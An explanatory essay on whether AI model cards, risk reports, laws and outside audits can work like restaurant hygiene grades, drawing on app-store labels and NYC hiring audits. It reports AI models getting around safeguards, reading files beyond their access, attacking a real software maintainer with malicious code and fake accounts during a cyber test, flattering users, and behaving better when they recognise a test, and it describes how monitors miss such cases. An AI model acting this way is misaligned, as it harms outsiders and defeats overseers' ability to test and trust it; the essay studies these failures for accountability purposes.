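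Later work has tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and other researchers released in 2025, first tests what a model believes when it isn't under pressure, then gives it a reason to say something else. It doesn't count ignorance as lying. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. The Future of Life Institute now uses the Center for AI Safety's tests as evidence, and these include tests of honesty under pressure.

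Gray Swan's results also suggest that its tests measure more than general capability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have the lowest cheating rates, while Google's newest models are among the best at resisting hidden instructions. If the tests measured only general capability, the same models should do best on every hazard. A fuller check would repeat Ren and colleagues' comparison with all 17 of Gray Swan's benchmarks. Customers would then know which scores reflect work on safety and which would have improved with the next model anyway.

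## Can a developer's own account of its system serve as a safety label?

Outside raters take much of their evidence from documents that AI companies write about themselves. These documents contain far more detail than a grade, and some include facts that embarrass the company. But few customers will read them, and nobody outside the company can check some of the most important claims. App stores and New York City have also relied on companies to describe their own conduct, and many of those companies gave incomplete or inaccurate accounts.

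### From two pages to three hundred

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They gave two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

One purpose of model cards was to stop developers from hiding bad results in an average. Suppose nine tenths of the photographs used to test a smile detector show people from one group, and the detector is right about 97% of those photographs and 77% of the rest. The developer can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A model card would give the accuracy for each group, so a buyer could see that the detector often fails for some people. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

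Chatbots have far more uses than a smile detector, so the cards grew longer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about 60 pages long. Anthropic's June 2026 card was 319 pages long, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an instalment of an AI newsletter. At two minutes a page, reading it would take more than ten hours. Even so, Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

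Companies can correct a card after they publish it. Two days after publishing its June *System Card* (2026) for those models, Anthropic added a list of changes to it. One change corrected charts that had shown the wrong model's name.

### One card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and begins with a four-page summary. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved people and organisations can use Mythos directly, because it helps with more requests in biology and, for some users, cybersecurity.

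| What Anthropic reports | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models | Partly; anyone can try similar requests on Fable 5.1 |
| It is Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of hidden instructions | Yes, with access to the model and the test |
| It could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon | Only testers who have access to a version without the biology safeguards |
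| While Anthropic's staff were using it, the model occasionally got around safeguards, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs | No; Anthropic holds the records |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low", up from "very low" | Outsiders can criticise the reasoning, but they can't see all the evidence |

A patient lay reader could learn a lot from the summary, including faults that companies usually leave out of advertisements. Anthropic admits, for instance, that this model is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach.

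The same reader might struggle to tell how much any of it matters. A rate below 0.01% could still mean nearly 100 cases in every million outputs, and the summary doesn't give the number of outputs. Readers also have to take Anthropic's word that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no separate goal of its own.

The word "low" is the closest thing in the card to a posted grade. A Los Angeles restaurant owner can't choose the threshold for an A, but Anthropic wrote its own risk thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a companion document from August, lists updated thresholds for two of the main dangers, automated AI research and the development of new biological or chemical weapons. The changes may be justified, since both the models and the tests have changed. But a customer still can't compare Anthropic's "low" with the rating another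 company gives itself under its own rules.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also hired outsiders. It cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as consistent with its own view on automated AI research. Outside tests can be quite limited. For the previous version, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR relied partly on further information from Anthropic to conclude that the model roughly followed the existing trend.

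Some results may also mislead the company. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize they are being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than the company believes. A model that behaves better during tests would get an undeservedly good card even from an honest developer.

### Empty sections and late cards

Most model cards are much shorter than Anthropic's. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 74% had a completed section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% on evaluation.

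*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a better result from 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% of which included some evaluation measure. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a card can mention an accuracy figure without having a full section on testing. Even in the smaller sample, only about a fifth of the cards covered interpretability, or how someone might understand why the model gives a particular answer. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared cards with published ethics guidelines and found that none included any information on interpretability or discussed trade-offs, such as giving up some accuracy to protect privacy.

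A complete model card may still be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance others got when using the models. Some of this gap may be innocent, since a hospital's data, for example, will differ from the developer's test data, but the model still performs worse than the hospital expected.

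Developers have one commercial reason to write better model cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads. But most people who choose models on Hugging Face are programmers, who know what to look for, so the public might respond less to better cards.

Large companies have also released models before publishing system cards for them, or without publishing one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its card in late August, so people used the model for about six weeks without any official account of its safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most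 advanced.

This is like letting a restaurant owner open a new kitchen and decide whether it needs a grade card. The delays matter more for AI because companies replace models often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. A card published six weeks late would have been unavailable for more than half of that period.

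### What the law now requires

Companies published the early cards voluntarily. California and the European Union now require some publication, and New York soon will.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2, 2026 |
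| What the public gets | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | A summary of the training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce serious risks |
| Who gets more detail | The state's emergency services office | A new state office | The EU's AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

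California's SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played, which they can do in a system card. A six-week delay like Grok 4's would now break the law if the model was above the training threshold.

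SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Only California's attorney general can sue. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to SB 53, also penalizes false statements.

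In Europe, a company that follows the Code of Practice sends the AI Office a full report on a model with serious risks, but publishes at most a summary. The Commission can fine companies for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though the AI Act still binds both.

The American penalties are small for companies this size. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. With a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine for a false statement would be $100,000, less than a company could easily lose by delaying a launch for a day. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal documents, which might worry it more than the fine. The same company could face a European fine of up to $300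 million.

These laws also leave out most everyday harms. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that exaggerated how well its chatbot handles a suicidal teenager would not break this part of the law, although general laws against deceptive advertising might apply.

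California's law has already produced one public dispute. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had not meant to require those safeguards for this model. The Midas Project could make the allegation only because OpenAI had published its framework.

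But a company can avoid such disputes by promising less. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" for these laws alongside its older safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the framework as weaker and pointed out that it contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Both can be right, because a company that faces penalties for breaking its own rules has a reason to write flexible ones.

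The state laws may not last in their current form. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of those laws.

### The missing audits in New York City

New York City has enforced a similar duty on employers since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must pay for an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool. This is stricter than pure self-attestation because an outsider measures the bias, but the employer still decides whether the law applies to its software.

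The central number in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law does not require any particular ratio, so an employer could post 0.75 and keep using the tool. Like Los Angeles's restaurant grades, the law relies on publicity.

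In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits, as a job seeker might. The students found audit results from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices about the tools from 13.

The other 373 employers may not all have broken the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules, which cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or outweighs the other factors in a decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Applicants can learn very little from a missing audit, as with a missing hygiene sticker in England.

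An employer also has a good reason not to post a bad result, since a rejected applicant could use a posted ratio of 0.6 in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for a first violation is $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

The state comptroller's office later checked how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 possible violations. Because these violations are unconfirmed and the auditors didn't choose employers at random, the figures can't show how common cheating is. They do show that the department missed possible violations that another government office could find.

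The city relied mainly on complaints and received only two in that period. The auditors called the city's information line to report problems with hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department. But better telephone routing would have helped only applicants who knew that employers had used software to assess them. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, quotes the auditors' conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective".

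Even the audits that employers post can be hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In some circumstances an audit can also use data from other employers, so the posted ratio might be a poor guide to the company where somebody is applying, much as a restaurant chain's average score is a poor guide to one branch. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, discuss similar problems with unreliable data and with groups that the required tests leave out. They sell audit software, so they have an interest in better rules, but they also collected and analysed audits that employers commissioned under the law.

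### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020. The labels show customers at a glance what kinds of data an app collects and whether the developer uses that data for tracking. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and Apple does not verify every answer before publishing it.

In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig and colleagues (2022) checked 1,759 apps against their Apple privacy labels. About a fifth of the apps were labeled as collecting no data. Of those, 80% contained at least one piece of tracking software, and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as somebody opened the app. Apple's definition of "collect" has exceptions, so a few of these labels may have been technically correct, though the tracking would still have surprised most customers.

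A larger study had a similar result. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps, recorded the data each one sent and compared it with the app's label. About two thirds of the apps did not match their labels. The most common fault was leaving out a kind of data altogether.

Google introduced its own version in 2022. The following year, the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the same developers' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. The comparison needed no special equipment because the labels and policies were both public.

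Many of the errors seem to be unintentional. When Li and colleagues (2022) watched twelve iPhone developers fill in labels, several misunderstood Apple's definitions or didn't know what third-party software in their apps did with users' data. Some declared more than they needed to. An AI developer has the same problem on a larger scale, since its staff can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Heavier penalties for lying would not prevent such mistakes.

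A label can be wrong even when outsiders can easily detect the error. We should expect errors in model cards to last longer than errors in app privacy labels, because researchers can monitor the data leaving a phone but can't observe an AI company training a model.

### The sites that wanted a seal

A website that wanted a privacy seal from TRUSTe described its own practices, and TRUSTe decided whether to accept the account. TRUSTe also skipped many of its yearly checks.

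In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether websites with the TRUSTe seal were safer than those without it. He looked up roughly half a million popular websites in SiteAdvisor, a service that checked for spyware and spam by automatically downloading programs and signing up for email. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

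The seal probably did not make any website worse. Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the sites with the most to gain from a seal were the ones that applied. An obscure site that gives away screensavers might need a seal to reassure its visitors, while a famous shop doesn't, and TRUSTe's requirements were too easy to keep the obscure sites out. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, did better.

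SiteAdvisor also measured something slightly different from what TRUSTe certified, since a website can send a lot of spam and still describe its privacy practices accurately. Almost 95% of the sites with a seal passed SiteAdvisor's tests, but a customer who felt safer because of the seal was, on average, mistaken.

Compulsory cards should suffer less from this problem, since trustworthy companies can't opt out and leave the cards to their least trustworthy competitors. If any developer can voluntarily declare that it meets a "responsible AI" standard, the declaration will be most valuable to an unknown company.

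### Why a company's own account is still worth having

No outsider knows as much about an AI model as the people who built it. An inspector given a week with Mythos 5.1 would probably not have seen the rare workarounds that Anthropic found by monitoring its own staff's use. Some problems are in the company rather than the model. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions from the same document, including a case of AI agents running without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, something no test of the finished model would have revealed.

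Legal liability should make specific statements more reliable. If a company writes that it ran a particular test on a given date, its own records can prove the statement false, and an employee may know that it is false. Liability is a much weaker check on a word like "low", because the attorney general would have to show that the company's judgment about an event that may never happen was both wrong and unreasonable. Lawyers may therefore encourage a company to replace facts with opinions.

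A published account also gives critics claims to dispute. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz recounts that the company told Congress in a letter that a faulty test set-up explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from this claim. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. In its September card, Anthropic cited the incidents as one reason it had become more uncertain about alignment.

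METR has done the most thorough public checks of Anthropic's reasoning. In an early review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but thought several of the supporting arguments were weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Review by a competent outsider can therefore improve a developer's own account, whereas a restaurant owner in Los Angeles can't improve a score by explaining it more clearly.

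The October review dealt with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had divided its argument into numbered claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably stop most serious attempts at harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

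Anyone who uses "low" as a label needs to know why the risk is low. If the safeguards work, the risk may stay low when the next model arrives, but if the model just isn't capable enough, the risk will rise as models improve, and they are improving quickly. Similarly, a restaurant may never have made anybody ill because its kitchen is clean or because it has very few customers. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

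The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. Still, someone who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

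The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company publicly called the speed-up significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of the estimate. Describing 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2" is much like recording a restaurant's score of 89 as a 90, although customers can ask the restaurant for the full inspection report.

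In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A few days later, Anthropic released its next model and decided that the model did not trigger the corresponding threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's other main risk judgments but complained that readers could not tell what result would have triggered a threshold.

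Readers can't settle this disagreement from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so the public knows roughly what evidence is missing. But anyone who doubts the conclusions has to trust METR or Anthropic, because nobody else can read the full report.

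## What would it take to inspect an AI system?

A food inspector in Los Angeles knows what to inspect because each grade card belongs to one kitchen at one address. A single AI model may run in a public chatbot with safety filters, in a version without them for selected customers, and inside the company that built it. The company may also replace the model within weeks, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

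Several of these difficulties came up in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with several models. In ten, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused and that AISI found no resulting harm.

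### The model, the product or the company

AISI tested a version that most people can't use. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI ran Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards of the related public model, Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

The safeguards might have changed the result. Anthropic had similar incidents in its own tests and later checked whether its product safeguards would have stopped the three it had studied in depth. It found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three, and that the filters in one mode of its coding tool would have blocked two. An inspector looking at the same incidents could therefore fail the model on its own but pass a product that adds filters to it.

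| Unit | What an inspector would do | What the result would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Test it with the filters off | The protections that customers normally get |
| Product | Use it as a customer would, with its filters and tools | Versions for selected customers or the company's own staff |
| Company | Read internal records, interview staff and check how the company monitors its models | How a particular product behaves today |

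An AI agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software that lets the model use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that a weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testing the model and harness together is more informative than testing the model alone, but it is expensive and must be repeated whenever the harness changes.

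Some faults lie only with the company. In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test had left the connection open. Examining the model would not have revealed that mistake. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore covered companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the danger from agents working inside the companies.

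The product is the closest thing to a restaurant kitchen for a customer, because it includes everything that affects the answer they get. But a catastrophe might start inside a developer's own offices, and the company is the better unit to inspect for that risk. If a single AI grade covered both, people couldn't tell whether the product or the company had the problem.

### Six versions under one label

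OpenAI's GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI kept changing it under the same name. If an inspector had examined it on the day it launched and issued a label valid for one year, the label would have covered later versions that the inspector had never examined.

| Date | What happened | Time until the next major change |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | Launch and inspection | About three months |
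| August 2024 | Major update | About three months |
| November 20, 2024 | Major update | 70 days |
| January 29, 2025 | Major update | 57 days |
| March 27, 2025 | Major update | 29 days |
| April 25, 2025 | Major update, which made the model flatter users | About four days |

The label would have covered six versions, and the inspected one would have been in use for about three of the twelve months. The label would still have been valid when the worst version appeared. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the April update had done well in its usual tests, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, and then restored the previous version. An inspector who checked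 only for new models would miss a prompt change like this one.

Updates have not slowed. Anthropic went through three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and at that pace an annual label would cover five or six.

A developer can also replace a model before an inspection of it is finished. METR published its review of Anthropic's case on automated research on November 5, 2026, but its verdict covered the models as of July 15, 113 days earlier. Such a delay matters more when models improve faster, and METR thinks Anthropic's models now do.

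Customers can sometimes learn about a new version of an AI system from an old version's test results, but successive versions can behave very differently. In a later AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. In this case, a label based on the first result would have been far too harsh on the second model.

A fixed expiry date therefore works poorly for AI. A better scheme would attach each result to a named version, run a short set of tests at every update, and repeat the full inspection after a large change. Someone other than the developer would have to define "large", since OpenAI's April update probably looked routine to the people who approved it.

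### When the model expects the visit

A restaurant owner who expects a reinspection can clean the kitchen beforehand. Evaluation awareness could have a similar effect, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would. Even without a warning from the developer, the model may recognise the test because the task looks artificial, with a convenient temptation and a user who doesn't behave like a real customer.

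In 2025, AI models could often recognise tests. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as the likelier one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit.

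Neither figure shows that the models behaved differently. AISI's follow-up to its July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing whether they did. The researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether it attacked someone who had nothing to do with the exercise.

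| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently say whether the Claude models released after Mythos 5 improved or only noticed that they were being tested. The newer models look far safer, but they raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

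XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic has some evidence for improvement, since its researchers found that extra alignment training made a model less likely to twist evidence in favour of finishing its task. Both explanations may be partly right. In Anthropic's own simulation of a similar incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That also suggests a real improvement, but 30% is far above the 1% and 0.3% that AISI found for the same two models. The two tests measured slightly different things, and a label based on either one alone would seem more precise than it is.

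A rough calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and behaves normally when it doesn't. If *s* is the share of test runs in which it is suspicious, then

normal rate of misbehaviour = observed rate ÷ (1 − *s*)

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and inspectors see misbehaviour in 1% of runs. If the model suspects a test in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in about 1.8% of the rest. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, that rate is 20%. If it always recognised the test, inspectors would see no misbehaviour, regardless of how it behaved in normal use.

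Nobody outside Anthropic can make this correction for its latest model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need to know the size of the effect to adjust the results.

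A related suspicion, that nothing in the test is real, can make a model look worse, because the model may attack more readily than it would on the real internet. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fake, and AISI left it out of part of the study for this reason. Restaurant inspectors don't face this problem, because cooks don't doubt that their customers are real. But in July, Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated and attacked them, so an inspector can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model called the situation simulated.

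Asking the model questions doesn't solve the problem either. Los Angeles inspectors ask kitchen staff how they work, and AISI tried something similar. It took the notes Mythos 5 had worked from in the incident and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person who wasn't part of the exercise. AISI then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue the task in a simulation. With enough added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task with all 16 statements, it attacked in every run. When AISI also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

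Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers depended on the audience too. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it no outside observer would see what it wrote.

### Surprise checks and real records

An unannounced AI inspection would have to be hidden from both the company and the model. Inspectors who arrive without warning may catch the developer's staff unprepared, but the model will still detect an artificial test. If the test tasks look exactly like ordinary work, the company can't prepare the model as easily, even when it knows the date.

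AI inspectors could pose as customers, like the mystery shoppers who check British hygiene stickers. They could open ordinary accounts, submit tasks modelled on real customers' requests and spread them over several months, so that neither the company nor the model could easily detect the tests. This would test the product as people use it. The method wouldn't work well for the most dangerous abilities, because a realistic test with live internet access might harm someone, as AISI discovered.

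Monitoring real use could catch what a short test misses, such as the rare workarounds that Anthropic found in its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. If these occurred in one output in 10,000, an inspector who checked 1,000 outputs would have about a 10% chance of seeing any, and would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A developer with millions of records can find such cases much more easily.

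Anthropic discovered its own incidents by searching records. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but that search missed a set containing a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review them. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search is evidence that records are useful, but because the transcripts came mostly from tests and training, it is weak evidence of how often customers meet similar behaviour.

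The tools that read these records can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. A restaurant inspector would make a similar mistake by accepting the manager's account without opening the refrigerator. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the incident.

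Customers may not want an inspector reading their conversations, and only the developer has copies. Inspectors would probably need to work inside the developer's company, or have the developer remove personal details first and then check that it removed nothing else.

### Who can get inside today

METR has the closest access that any company has publicly described. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

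Anthropic can demand that METR remove material in certain categories, and it decides what falls into them, but it can't veto METR's findings. The categories include customer data, legally privileged advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models, according to a Ukrainian article on the arrangement (Syzov, 2026). METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

In November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

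| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company | The EU's AI Act |
| Limits on what it can publish | Anthropic can remove material in set categories | OpenAI can remove confidential material and request delays | The Commission must protect trade secrets |
| Power over a release | None | None | It can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market |

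Since August, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the only arrangement in the table that resembles a food inspector's authority. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have trouble investigating a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

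The bank comparison also overstates METR's position. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

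The objection about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, while Anthropic's agreement for METR's investigation of the four incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. But an inspector without legal power can still inform the public. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed, including doubts about the company's monitoring.

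How much the public can learn is a separate problem. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment of AI-assisted research. When a British parliamentary committee asked about that evidence, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4 to provide it, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

That assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's work on one question about one company. In the same time, a food inspector who made five visits a day would inspect about 700 restaurants.

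### How sure can the inspector be?

Since audits can differ this much in depth, a label should state how closely the inspector looked. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time with limited access to private information. At the fourth, they verify the company's conduct continuously and thoroughly enough to detect deliberate deception, a degree of scrutiny that might be needed to enforce a treaty. Brundage and colleagues suggest the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as an early goal for the most advanced.

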